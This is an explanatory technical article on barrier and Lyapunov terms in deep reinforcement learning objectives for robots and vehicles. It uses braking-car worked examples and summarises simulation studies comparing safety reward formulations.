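# Barrier and stability terms in deep reinforcement learning objectives, and what they guarantee after deployment

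## What are barrier functions, stability functions and reinforcement learning objectives?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time; deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to do this. The usual objective accounts for collisions or instability only if the designer writes them into the reward. Control theory, the older engineering discipline of making machines behave predictably, has a standard tool for each problem. A barrier function measures how much room a system has before it leaves a safe region, and limiting how fast that room shrinks keeps the system inside. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from its target, and if that measure always falls, the system settles there. Since about 2017, researchers have built both into the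 training objectives of neural-network controllers.

### The reinforcement learning objective

At each time step the controller reads a state s, which for a vehicle might hold position and speed, and applies an action a. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward r. The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, control engineers call the environment the "plant" and the agent the "controller", and they minimise costs, whereas reinforcement learning maximises rewards.

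Training aims at the discounted return, a weighted sum of all future rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far into the future the objective extends. The same overview gives the rule of thumb that γ = 1 − 1/T corresponds to a horizon of about T steps, so with steps of 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of roughly two seconds. An event ten seconds away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. This matters for safety because a crash can become unavoidable for a fast vehicle long before it happens.

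The value function J(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. (Most papers write it V, which is easily confused with the Lyapunov function.) A related function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Many deep methods use two networks, an actor that serves as the policy and a critic that estimates J or Q, as *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes. After each step, the training program compares the critic's earlier estimate J(s) with r + γJ(s′), where s′ is the next state. It uses the difference, called the temporal-difference error, to correct the critic and to make the actor favour actions that turned out better than expected. A safety or stability term can therefore go into the reward, the critic or the actor's loss.

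### Failure, viability and the braking car

Suppose a car is approaching a wall. Its state is its distance d to the wall and its speed v, and its only action is an acceleration a between −2 m/s² (full braking) and 0 (coasting). *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar car with stronger brakes and rewards gentle driving with −a² at each step. With this reward alone, the car achieves the highest possible return, zero, by never braking and coasting into the wall. Another term or a constraint has to represent the wall.

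The failure set is the set of states the system must never reach, which here are those in which the car is at the wall and still moving. Avoiding this set one step at a time is not enough. At d = 3 m and v = 4 m/s the car has not crashed, but stopping at 2 m/s² takes v²/(2 × 2) = 4 m. Even under full braking, it hits the wall one second later at 2 m/s. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard term "viability kernel" for the set of states from which at least one controller can avoid failure for ever. Once a trajectory leaves the kernel, it reaches the failure set within finite time whatever the controller does. For the car, the kernel is the region where d ≥ v²/4.

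Whether a state is in the kernel depends on the machine and its brakes, but whether a policy stays safe from that state also depends on the policy. Yang and colleagues show the difference with a small neural network trained on their braking task. After 50 training steps, the policy let the car leave the kernel, the region from which it could still stop. The car had not yet reached the wall or broken any rule, but it crashed some steps later. After 10,000 training steps, a trajectory from the same experiment stayed inside the kernel. A policy therefore has its own set of safe starting states, which usually grows during training and can never be larger than the kernel.

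A set of states is forward invariant under a policy if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. If the set also contains no failure states, the policy is safe, in the strict sense, from every state in the set. Much of the theory concerns how to find such a set and a policy that keeps the system inside it.

### The barrier condition

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set by a function h of the state: h is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the car a suitable choice is

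h = d − v²/4,

the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. It is a special case of a formula in Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, distance to the boundary minus v²/(2u), where u is the greatest deceleration. They also explain why the more obvious choice, h = d, does not work. A car at the wall with speed left has d = 0, which counts as safe, yet no braking can keep it from going further. Besides, the rate of change of d is −v, in which the acceleration does not appear, so the condition on that rate offers no guidance about what to do with the brakes.

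The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α > 0.

Far from the edge, where h is large, h may drop quickly; as h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decline shrinks to nothing. (Ames and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of αh.) That this keeps h from going negative takes two lines to show. Multiply h by e^{αt} and differentiate:

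d/dt (e^{αt}h) = e^{αt}(dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0.

The product never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^{−αt}. If h starts at zero or above, it stays there.

A simpler rule would forbid h to fall at all. That also keeps the system safe, but Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, call it too restrictive, and the car makes the reason plain. Differentiating gives dh/dt = −v(1 + a/2), which is negative for anything short of full braking. Under the simpler rule a moving car would have to brake as hard as it can even a kilometre from the wall. The barrier condition works out instead as a ≤ 2(αh/v − 1). With α = 1 per second and a speed of 4 m/s, it has these consequences:

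| Distance to wall | h | Acceleration the condition permits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 m | a ≤ 1, so coasting is fine |
| 5 m | 1 m | a ≤ −1.5, firm braking |
| 4 m | 0 m | a ≤ −2, full braking |
| 3 m | −1 m | a ≤ −2.5, more than the brakes can give |

The quantity dh/dt + αh is the barrier residual. At 5 m it is +1 under full braking and −3 if the car coasts. A negative residual means the barrier condition is violated, and its size measures how badly. The residual is attractive as a training signal because it gives this information before any collision.

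Reinforcement learning runs in steps, so most papers use a discrete-time form in which h at the next step must be at least ρ times its current value, for some ρ from 0 up to but not including 1. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) writes the factor as 1 − γ, where γ is not a discount factor, and notes that a slower decay keeps the state further from the edge. Applying the condition repeatedly, as *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) does, shows that after k steps h is at least ρᵏ times its starting value, so it stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. With ρ = 0.9 and h = 1 m at the start, h is at least about 0.35 m after ten steps. A training program can check the discrete form from recorded transitions, without a formula for the dynamics.

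Papers differ on which sign of h means safe. Ames and colleagues and Guerrier and colleagues use h ≥ 0. Yang and colleagues use h ≤ 0, as do Kushwaha and Biron (2025) in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, so their inequalities are reversed. Copying a penalty term from one paper into code written for the other convention will reward the car for approaching the wall.

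For h to count as a control barrier function, some allowed action must satisfy the condition at every state in the safe set. Guaranteeing safety also requires the policy in use to take such an action at every state its trajectories visit. Chen and colleagues call a function that merely has the right signs in the right places a "candidate", and reserve "valid" for one with an allowed action that satisfies the condition everywhere in its safe set. They add that a barrier without this property may do well in every test case and still carry no guarantee for untested cases. From here on, "certificate" means a barrier or Lyapunov function whose conditions someone has shown to hold for a particular policy and model over a whole region.

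Whether a barrier function keeps a car safe depends on the model of the car's motion as well as on the policy. Under the exact laws of motion, a car with h = 0 that brakes fully comes to rest at the wall. But Yang and colleagues, like many simulators, update the position in steps of 0.1 seconds using the speed at the start of each step. Under that update, with brakes of 2 m/s², h falls by a centimetre per step even at full braking. A car travelling at 4 m/s with h = 0 is 4 m from the wall but needs 4.2 m to stop, so it crashes. The function is therefore a valid barrier under the exact laws but narrowly fails under the stepwise update. Researchers do not always check that a barrier is valid for their model. Yang and colleagues say they chose the decay constant in their braking example by trial, without verifying that an allowed action always exists.

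Behavior outside the safe set also depends on the machine. If it can meet the barrier condition there too, h must rise, and a system that noise has pushed out of the safe set moves back toward it. Ames and colleagues count this among the method's practical advantages. At d = 3 m and v = 4 m/s, however, the car cannot meet the condition, because even full braking only holds h at −1 until impact.

For a car and a wall, the set where h ≥ 0 is the whole viability kernel. In larger systems, the kernel is usually too hard to compute. Chen and colleagues say the standard numerical method, which solves a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, is usually limited to about four state dimensions, while a walking robot has dozens. Designers therefore use a smaller safe set that they can describe, and accept a policy that is more cautious than necessary.

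### The Lyapunov conditions

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory until it reaches the target. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a ball rolling on a flat surface with friction. Its kinetic energy only decreases, so it must come to rest, though we may not know where or when. In control, the function is often more abstract, such as the squared distance from the desired state.

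If dV/dt is only known to be zero or less, V cannot grow but might stall above zero, and Kushwaha and Biron point out that proving convergence then takes an additional argument. The stronger requirement dV/dt ≤ −cV, with c > 0, ensures that V shrinks to zero, because the same calculation as for the barrier gives V(t) ≤ V(0)e^{−ct}. In discrete time, V at the next step must be at most 1 − c times its current value, with c between 0 and 1. *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2021) presents both the barrier and Lyapunov conditions in this form. The barrier condition gives h an exponentially decaying lower bound, and the Lyapunov condition gives V an exponentially decaying upper bound.

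Perkins and Barto prove a version that suits learning systems because it holds however the learner picks its actions. Suppose that every action available outside a target region either enters the region or lowers V by at least some fixed amount Δ. Then the system reaches the region in at most V/Δ steps, rounded up, where V is the starting value. If V starts at 10 and Δ = 0.5, the system takes at most twenty steps, even if the learner acts at random. The guarantee depends entirely on the designer building a set of actions with this property.

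A Lyapunov function also provides some safety. Since V never rises, the system cannot leave the region where V does not exceed its starting value, and if that region lies outside the failure set, no collision can occur. Ames and colleagues consider this a poor substitute for a barrier. The Lyapunov condition also prevents the system from leaving any smaller region of this kind once it enters, so the system can never back away from the target, even to go around an obstacle.

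### Why a stable system can be unsafe

A robot on a flat floor starts at the point (4, 0), and its charging dock is at (0, 0). Its controller drives it straight towards the dock at a speed equal to the remaining distance. With V as the squared distance, dV/dt = −2V, so the system is exponentially stable. If a pillar of radius 0.5 m stands at (2, 0), the planned path runs through it, but V still falls smoothly from 16 towards zero along that path because the Lyapunov conditions do not refer to obstacles. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that a system may be able to reach its target only by crossing an unsafe region.

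Conversely, a barrier function can keep a system safe without bringing it to its goal. A parked car is the extreme example, since it satisfies every barrier condition indefinitely. If the robot has a barrier function for the pillar, and its velocity is changed only as much as the barrier condition requires, it slows down as it approaches the near edge at (2.5, 0) and stays there permanently. *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (2026) reports such a case from simulation, where a barrier controller kept a moving point out of a newly added unsafe region but left it stuck far from its destination.

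Computer scientists describe this division as one between safety, which means that bad things never happen, and liveness, which means that good things eventually do. Ames and colleagues trace the notion of safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness and treat convergence to a target as a kind of liveness. Meng and colleagues define a system as having both properties when the target attracts every trajectory from the chosen starting states and none of those trajectories touches the unsafe set. They also prove that for any such system there is a single smooth function that certifies both properties, defined only on states from which the system both converges and stays safe. They note that the theorem does not show how to find this function, so in practice designers write two terms and have to deal with the conflicts between them.

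### What "safe" can mean

People who agree on the failure set may still mean different things when they call a policy safe. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks the possible safety claims by strength.

The strongest claim is that the system never enters the failure set, from any permitted starting state and under any disturbance the model allows. Forward invariance is a claim of this kind, and it holds if the policy satisfies the barrier condition everywhere and the model is correct.

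A weaker claim bounds the probability of a violation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it for a whole episode:

P(the state is safe at every step from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here, "at every step" means that the probability covers all steps together. Brunke and colleagues state their version for each time step separately, and the two probabilities can differ greatly. For example, a delivery robot that stays in its lane with probability 0.999 at each step, independently of the other steps, has only about a 37% chance of staying in its lane for a thousand steps.

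A bound on expected cost is weaker still. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, for instance 1 for every step in an unsafe state, and the policy must maximise expected return while keeping expected accumulated cost under a limit. This is a constrained Markov decision process, the most common formal setting for safe reinforcement learning. Because the limit applies to an average, policies that break a rule at very different rates can have the same expected cost. A policy that leaves its lane for ten steps in one episode out of a hundred has an expected cost of 0.1, and so does one that leaves it for a single step in one episode out of ten, though the second strays in ten times as many episodes. Discounting also reduces the weight of late failures. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, a policy that crashes the car at step 100 of every episode has an expected discounted cost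 of 0.006 at γ = 0.95, which is under a limit of 0.01.

Mestres and colleagues explain that, with a suitable choice of cost, a bound on expected cost implies a bound on the probability of a violation. If every unsafe step costs 1 and there is no discounting, the expected cost is at least as large as the chance of one or more unsafe steps, so a cost limit of 0.01 also caps that chance at 1%. A bound on the probability does not imply the same bound on expected cost, because a rare violation may last many steps. The distinctions nearly disappear when costs are never negative and the limit is zero, since, as Yang and colleagues observe, every cost must then be zero. In training, however, people mostly use positive limits and estimates from samples. Kushwaha and Biron warn that many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes bound the expected cost but do not by themselves ensure forward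 invariance.

A penalty in the reward does not by itself establish any of these claims. Brunke and colleagues place it at their lowest safety level, where the objective only encourages the policy to satisfy the constraint. Guerrier and colleagues describe methods with soft constraints as leaving the learner's actions alone during exploration and aiming for a policy that eventually behaves well. Methods with hard constraints instead change an action before it does damage, usually through a safety filter, a run-time component that replaces the policy's action with a nearby one that meets the safety condition.

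### Origins

The word "barrier" comes from numerical optimisation, where, as Ames and colleagues recount, one adds a term to the cost function to keep the search out of undesirable regions. The first control barrier functions still grew without limit at the edge of the safe set. Mitio Nagumo had already worked out the condition for staying inside a set in 1942, which is that h must not be decreasing on the boundary. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated his German paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. The modern barrier condition extends Nagumo's from the boundary to the whole safe set. In reinforcement learning, Kushwaha and Biron date the first use of Lyapunov functions to Perkins and Barto, whose 2002 learner switched among controllers designed so that any order of switching was safe. Deep learning methods took on problems of a different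 scale, but most lacked this built-in guarantee. In 2017 Berkenkamp and colleagues used a statistical model of the dynamics to estimate how large a region a Lyapunov function could certify. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) applied Lyapunov functions to constrained Markov decision processes in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and in 2019 Cheng and colleagues combined a barrier-based controller with a model-free learner. Kushwaha and Biron see a decisive shift since 2017 towards methods that need no model of the system, and find that work combining barrier and Lyapunov functions has been the most active area since 2022.

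## How is a barrier term written into the reward, and does it reduce collisions?

The simplest way to use a barrier function in deep reinforcement learning leaves the learning algorithm alone and adds a safety term to the reward:

r = r_task + w · r_safe

The weight w sets how much safety counts relative to speed, comfort or progress. In simulation, policies trained with a barrier term usually fail less often than those trained without one, but the gain depends heavily on the term's form, its weight and the baseline.

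The forms differ mainly in when the term first becomes negative and in whether it depends on the controller's current action. To see both differences, suppose the braking car is 6 m from the wall, travelling at 4 m/s, and can brake at no more than 2 m/s². It needs 4 m to stop, so h = 6 − 4 = 2 m, and it can coast for another half a second before a crash becomes unavoidable.

### Penalties for contact and closeness

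A fixed collision penalty subtracts a constant at every step in which the robot touches an obstacle. The designer needs a collision detector but no model of the dynamics. If the car coasts toward an obstacle from 6 m away, the penalty arrives 1.5 seconds later. With steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.95, a penalty 15 steps ahead still has a weight of 0.46, so the critic can in principle carry it back to earlier states. But the critic has to learn this from crashes, and a crash doesn't show which earlier action was the mistake. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) adds that when collisions are rare in training, the policy gets little data on the consequences of unsafe actions, and learning becomes slow and unstable.

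A distance penalty starts before contact. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) uses a common version as a baseline, which is zero beyond a threshold distance and falls linearly to −1 at contact. With a threshold of 3 m, the car receives no penalty at 6 m. If it coasts at 4 m/s, the penalty starts 0.75 seconds later, which is 0.25 seconds after the car could last have stopped in time. A threshold of 5 m would be early enough at this speed, but at 8 m/s the car needs 16 m to stop, and a threshold of 16 m would also penalise a car moving at walking pace.

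The other baseline replaces distance with time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. With a threshold of two seconds, the car at 6 m is 1.5 seconds from impact and receives −0.25. This is an improvement, but one threshold still doesn't suit every speed. The car has to start braking one second before impact at 4 m/s, two seconds before at 8 m/s and three seconds before at 12 m/s, so above 8 m/s the penalty starts too late. Both penalties also depend only on the current state. At 6 m the car gets the same −0.25 whether it is coasting or braking fully, and braking improves the reward only in later steps.

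### Barriers that grow without limit

Another form, taken from numerical optimisation, is a penalty that goes to infinity as h approaches zero. The logarithmic version is r_safe = ln h and the inverse version is r_safe = −1/h. At h = 0.1 m they give −2.3 and −10, and at h = 0.001 m they give −6.9 and −1,000. The logarithm is positive when h is above 1, so it adds a bonus for extra distance when the agent is far from the wall. *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) removes this side effect by subtracting the barrier's value and slope at a chosen central point, so that the penalty is zero there and positive elsewhere.

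A simulated robot can violate the constraint despite an infinite penalty, because it moves in steps and can jump over the states where the penalty is steep. Coasting at 4 m/s, the car loses 0.4 m of h per step. It can go from h = 0.3, where the logarithmic term is only −1.2, straight to h = −0.1, where the term is undefined. Zhang and colleagues warn that such abrupt changes in cost can make the weights of the actor and critic networks diverge.

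The usual repair is to swap the logarithm for a quadratic close to the boundary. Kim, Lee and Park (2024), in *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*, use such a relaxed barrier. A quadratic that matches the logarithm's value, slope and curvature at a small margin δ gives this penalty:

B(h) = −ln h, if h > δ

B(h) = ½[((h − 2δ)/δ)² − 1] − ln δ, if h ≤ δ

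With δ = 0.1 m, the penalty is 3.8 at h = 0 and about 74 at h = −1. It is finite everywhere, and after a violation it still decreases towards the safe region. A smaller δ makes the quadratic steeper and brings back the original problem.

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) instead compresses the logarithm into the range from 0 to 1. If u is the constrained quantity, scaled to equal 1 at its limit, the penalty works out as 1 − (1 − u)^κ, with κ > 1. This penalty is bounded, but its slope falls to zero at the limit. With κ = 2, moving from u = 0 to 0.1 raises the penalty by 0.19, while moving from 0.9 to 1 raises it by only 0.01. A policy already near the limit therefore gains little from backing off slightly. Both studies constrain how a legged robot moves, so their results provide little evidence about collision rates.

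### Penalising a negative barrier residual

The remaining form uses the barrier condition itself. The residual is dh/dt + αh, and for the car at 6 m and 4 m/s, with α = 0.5, it is

−4(1 + a/2) + 0.5 × 2 = −3 − 2a.

The barrier condition requires the residual to be zero or more, so the car's acceleration must be −1.5 m/s² or below. The residual is −3 for coasting, −1 for braking at 1 m/s², and +1 for full braking. A penalty on negative residuals therefore penalizes coasting and gentle braking, but not full braking, half a second before the car reaches the point where even full braking can't prevent a collision. The table compares the terms for a car that coasts all the way at 4 m/s.

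| Distance to wall | h | Distance penalty (3 m) | Time-to-collision penalty (2 s) | Logarithmic term | Residual (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 8 m | 0 | 0 | +2.1 | 0 |
| 6 m | 2 m | 0 | −0.25 | +0.7 | −3 |
| 4.1 m | 0.1 m | 0 | −0.49 | −2.3 | −3.95 |
| 3 m | −1 m | 0 | −0.63 | undefined | −4.5 |
| 2 m | −2 m | −0.33 | −0.75 | undefined | −5 |

Much of this advantage comes from including the braking distance in h. If h is just the distance d, the residual is αd − v, which is negative exactly when d/v is less than 1/α. With α = 0.5, this is equivalent to a two-second time-to-collision rule.

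Designers add the residual to the reward in three ways. The unclipped version uses the whole residual, positive or negative. Without discounting, the dh/dt part adds up over an episode to the final value of h minus the starting value, whatever happens in between. The remaining αh term rewards the agent at every step for being far from the boundary, so a car parked 100 m from the wall would receive 50 per step. Positive residuals can also offset violations, since three steps of +1 cancel one of −3.

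Yang, Werner and colleagues use a one-sided version, min(dh/dt + αh, 0), which removes both problems. Any action that satisfies the barrier condition scores zero, so braking harder than necessary adds no reward. Xu and Alrifaee also bound the term from below, dividing the violation by a threshold and capping the penalty at −1 so that a single very bad step cannot dominate training. The drawback is that all violations beyond the threshold receive the same penalty, however severe they are.

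An early example of the unclipped version is Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*. They estimated dh/dt from successive states, which made a model unnecessary, and kept joint angles within a range. For a pole balanced on a cart, with angle θ, angular velocity ω and permitted range ±φ, their added reward is proportional to

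(φ² − θ²) − 2θω.

The first part is largest when the pole is upright, and the second is positive when the pole is swinging back towards upright. Because this h peaks in the middle of the range, the policy cannot keep increasing its reward by moving away from the boundary, as the car could. They also tried an exponential h that is nearly flat inside the range and drops sharply outside it, which leaves the joints freer to move.

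In Nilaksh and colleagues' simulations of walking robots, with ten random seeds each, training converged 1.4 to 2.8 times faster with the shaped rewards than with the standard reward. The best humanoid policy used about 49% as much energy for the same kinetic energy. On a real four-legged Unitree Go1, the policy with the barrier term walked without falling after 2,500 training episodes, while the standard policy fell after 5,000. They tested only joint-angle barriers and reported no collision rates, so these results show gains in efficiency and gait but not whether the barrier term reduces collisions. They write that their formulation "inherently satisfies constraints", but later concede that it gives no safety guarantee.

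### Experiments with obstacles and traffic

Xu and Alrifaee compared a barrier reward with the distance and time-to-collision rewards at a simulated four-way intersection. Several small vehicles each received the others' states by radio and learned their own steering and acceleration. They changed only the safety term and kept the learning algorithm and its settings fixed. In a 60-second test, the group scored +1 each time a vehicle reached its exit and −1 for each collision, with a deduction for harsh acceleration and jerk. They tried nine values of the barrier reward's single threshold. The other two rewards each have one threshold for the road edge and one for other vehicles, and they tried a grid of combinations.

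| Safety term | Mean score over all settings | Standard deviation over settings | Best score | Filter correction needed by the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier residual | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The last column measures how strongly a barrier-based safety filter would have corrected the policy's actions, although the vehicles carried out the original actions. This measure somewhat favours the policy trained with the barrier reward, because its training used the same conditions that the filter checks.

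The study gives good evidence that the barrier reward is easier to tune, since every setting gave a positive score and many settings of the other two rewards did not. The evidence that it performs better after careful tuning is weaker. It beats the best time-to-collision policy by 0.8, which is less than the standard deviation of its own scores across settings. The best time-to-collision policy used the longest time threshold and the shortest road threshold in the grid, and the best barrier setting was also at the end of its range, so a wider search might have improved either one. The score also combines traffic flow with safety. Before the comfort deduction, a score of 9 could mean ten exits and one collision, or twenty exits and eleven collisions.

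The vehicles were also unusually easy to stop, needing at most 10 cm to brake at 5 m/s² from their top speed of 1 m/s. Xu and Alrifaee built h from the gap between vehicles and predicted its change over the next 0.1 seconds, including the effect of acceleration. Braking would barely change the same prediction for the braking car, because without braking it closes 40 cm of the gap in 0.1 seconds, and full braking reduces that by only 1 cm.

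Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, call the one-step condition in their group's earlier reward myopic because it penalises an unsafe action only when a violation is imminent. They instead predict what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route, and use the smallest gap during braking as the barrier value. For a single car and a wall, this gap is d − v²/4, the h used here. A computer can also calculate it for many vehicles on curved roads, where nobody can write down a formula.

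Yang, Werner and colleagues report a larger effect in a simpler setting, where a disc-shaped robot had to reach a random goal in a flat world with random obstacles. The reward's safety term combined the one-sided residual with a bounded penalty for departing from the action a safety filter would choose, each with a weight of 100. The policy trained with this reward succeeded in 91.9% of 1,000 random test worlds, compared with 51.4% for the policy trained on the ordinary reward. Random disturbances to the robot's motion lowered the safety-trained policy's success rate to 87.6%. A policy trained with both this reward and a safety filter succeeded in 92.7% of worlds after the filter was removed.

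Part of this gain probably comes from the ordinary reward's weak collision penalty rather than the barrier term. The ordinary reward gave up to 20 points per step for moving towards the goal and subtracted one point for hitting an obstacle, so the robot had almost no reason to avoid obstacles apart from losing later progress. A baseline with a much larger collision penalty would show how much the residual itself contributes.

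The policy also set the robot's velocity directly, so the robot had no inertia and could stop at once. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls such systems passively safe around fixed obstacles, because a command of zero keeps them safe and simple geometric constraints are enough to prevent collisions. Good results on them are weak evidence about machines that need room to brake. In a simulation of a robot moving through a crowd, Kim found that a barrier-based reward can improve behaviour without establishing formal safety. Kim describes policies trained this way as "safety-informed" at best, since the task reward can still outweigh the penalty.

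### When collisions do not end the episode

Many training programs end the episode when the robot crashes. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) object that real collisions have lasting consequences, such as continuing damage or a robot stuck against a tree. In their simulation, both the episode and the penalty continue after a collision.

The robot drives at a fixed 0.2 m/s in an arena 1.5 m across and controls only how fast it turns. It receives +10 for reaching a goal and −10 for colliding with a single obstacle. If a collision means that the robot and the obstacle overlap, driving straight through the middle of the obstacle takes about 40 steps at −10 each, for a total penalty of 400 points, forty times the reward for reaching the goal.

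They trained four versions with ten random seeds each, all based on soft actor-critic, a standard deep learning algorithm:

- The plain version, with no barrier function, never learned to reach the goal. Its returns stayed near zero with a filter switched on in testing and were negative without one.
- The reward version added a penalty near the obstacle for differing from the action that a barrier-based controller would take. It also failed, and in tests the robot moved more or less at random.
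- The filter version replaced unsafe actions during training. The robot learned to reach the goal, but when they switched the filter off, it drove through the obstacle.
- The decay version, called CBF Decay, blended the barrier-based action with the policy's own and reduced the barrier's share to zero over five million steps. By the end, the robot reached the goal and avoided the obstacle without help, and it could recover after a collision.

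They then ran a learned policy on a real four-wheeled robot from ten starting positions, and its paths closely matched the simulated ones.

Guerrier and colleagues conclude that relying on reward signals alone hinders learning. The failure of the reward version is evidence against that particular reward, but weaker evidence against barrier rewards in general, because the penalty applied only within 0.45 m of the obstacle's centre. At 0.2 m/s, with a maximum turning rate of 0.7 radians per second, the robot's tightest turn has a radius of 0.29 m, so a robot heading straight for the obstacle has to start turning at about 0.62 m to avoid contact. As with the car's 3 m distance penalty, the penalty began too late for the robot to avoid a collision. The filter could also slow the robot down, which the reward version could not. A residual penalty that took the turning circle into account would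 have started earlier. The formula in the paper also has no minus sign, although the text describes a penalty, so the sign is worth checking before reusing the term.

Ending the episode when a collision occurs can also cause problems. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a robot arm that moves its tip between pillars. In preliminary training, where collisions ended the episode, the policy without an extra distance-based safety term collapsed to a 100% collision rate. This may have happened because the reward also included a small penalty for every step, so crashing avoided further penalties. The final experiments let the arm pass through the pillars and subtracted 0.2 from the reward for every step inside one.

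### Choosing the weight

A small calculation shows why the weight matters. Give the car the gentle-driving reward −a², add w times the one-sided residual, and look only at the current step. At 6 m and 4 m/s it chooses a to maximise

−a² + w(−3 − 2a), for a between −1.5 and 0.

The best choice is a = −w until w reaches 1.5, and a = −1.5 after that. With w = 0.5, the car brakes at 0.5 m/s², a third of what the barrier condition requires, and incurs a penalty for the shortfall. Training would also count later penalties, which push towards more braking, but a weight that is too low would still trade safety for comfort.

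A very high weight can instead make training numerically unstable and reduce performance, as Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*. They derive bounds on the weights within which the best policy for the reward also solves the original constrained problem, and they use a staged curriculum to make training with such weights workable. The learner first finds the fastest route to the target without the safety constraint, then the fastest route with it, and finally the route that best meets the designer's objective. Each stage starts from the previous policy, and the second stage also supplies an estimate needed to set the final weights. In simulations with several moving agents, policies trained this way met the constraints more often than policies trained with the original reward settings. Other groups start with loose constraints and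 tighten them gradually, which reduces instability but still leaves the designer to guess the final weight.

Putting the safety term on a fixed scale also helps. Xu and Alrifaee keep it between −1 and 0 and limit the progress reward to 0.1 per step, which leaves only the violation threshold to tune. Kim, Lee and Park keep a constant weight and rescale the advantages, the estimates of how much better each action was than expected, before every policy update, so a sudden large barrier penalty does not produce an equally large change in the policy. Neither method determines how much safety should count relative to the rest of the reward. Yang, Werner and colleagues note that reward shaping alone is often sensitive to the choice of penalty weights and may not be enough where safety is critical.

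### Over-cautious policies

The constant α also affects how cautious the robot is. A small α makes it slow down far from the obstacle. A car coasting at 4 m/s incurs its first residual penalty at 44 m from the wall with α = 0.1, at 12 m with α = 0.5 and at 6 m with α = 2. To avoid the penalty at 6 m, the car must brake at 1.9 m/s² with α = 0.1 and at 1.5 m/s² with α = 0.5, but it doesn't need to brake with α = 2. Kim notes that with a large α the robot approaches fast and must stop at the last moment, which may take more force than its motors or brakes can provide. The car's h already includes its braking distance, so full braking is always enough in theory, but a delay in the brakes would quickly use up the 2 m of margin it has at 6 m. A sensible choice of α therefore depends on how well the designer knows the machine.

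Raising α does not help if standing still is the best policy. A stopped car has no negative residual anywhere in the safe set, so the task reward has to make moving worthwhile. Yang, Werner and colleagues reward progress and subtract 10 points when time runs out. The one-sided residual also helps because it gives no bonus for keeping a greater distance than necessary.

Crude geometry also makes a barrier more conservative. Many designers surround a car with circles because the distance between circles is easy to compute, but the circles stick out beyond the car's sides. In a narrow lane, the computed h can be negative while the real car has room to pass. Xu and colleagues observe that such approximations make barrier-based filters conservative and can cause traffic deadlock. A reward built from the same h would also discourage these harmless manoeuvres. The newer barrier from Xu and colleagues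 uses the exact rectangles of the vehicles and the actual edges of the road.

### Many obstacles at once

With several obstacles, the designer has to combine the residuals into one number. Xu and Alrifaee average the penalties over all other vehicles, then average the result with the penalties for the left and right road edges. This keeps the term between −1 and 0 however heavy the traffic is, but it shrinks the penalty for endangering any one vehicle. With four other vehicles, the worst possible violation towards one of them lowers the reward by 1/4 × 1/3, or about 0.083, while driving at full speed adds up to 0.1 in the same step. With twenty others, the same violation lowers the reward by less than 0.02.

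Summing the penalties would avoid the dilution, but the total would grow with traffic, so a penalty weight that suits a quiet road could make vehicles stop on a busy one. Yang, Werner and colleagues define h as the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall and compute one residual from it. This works well for a robot that can stop at once, because any obstacle becomes the nearest one before the robot can hit it.

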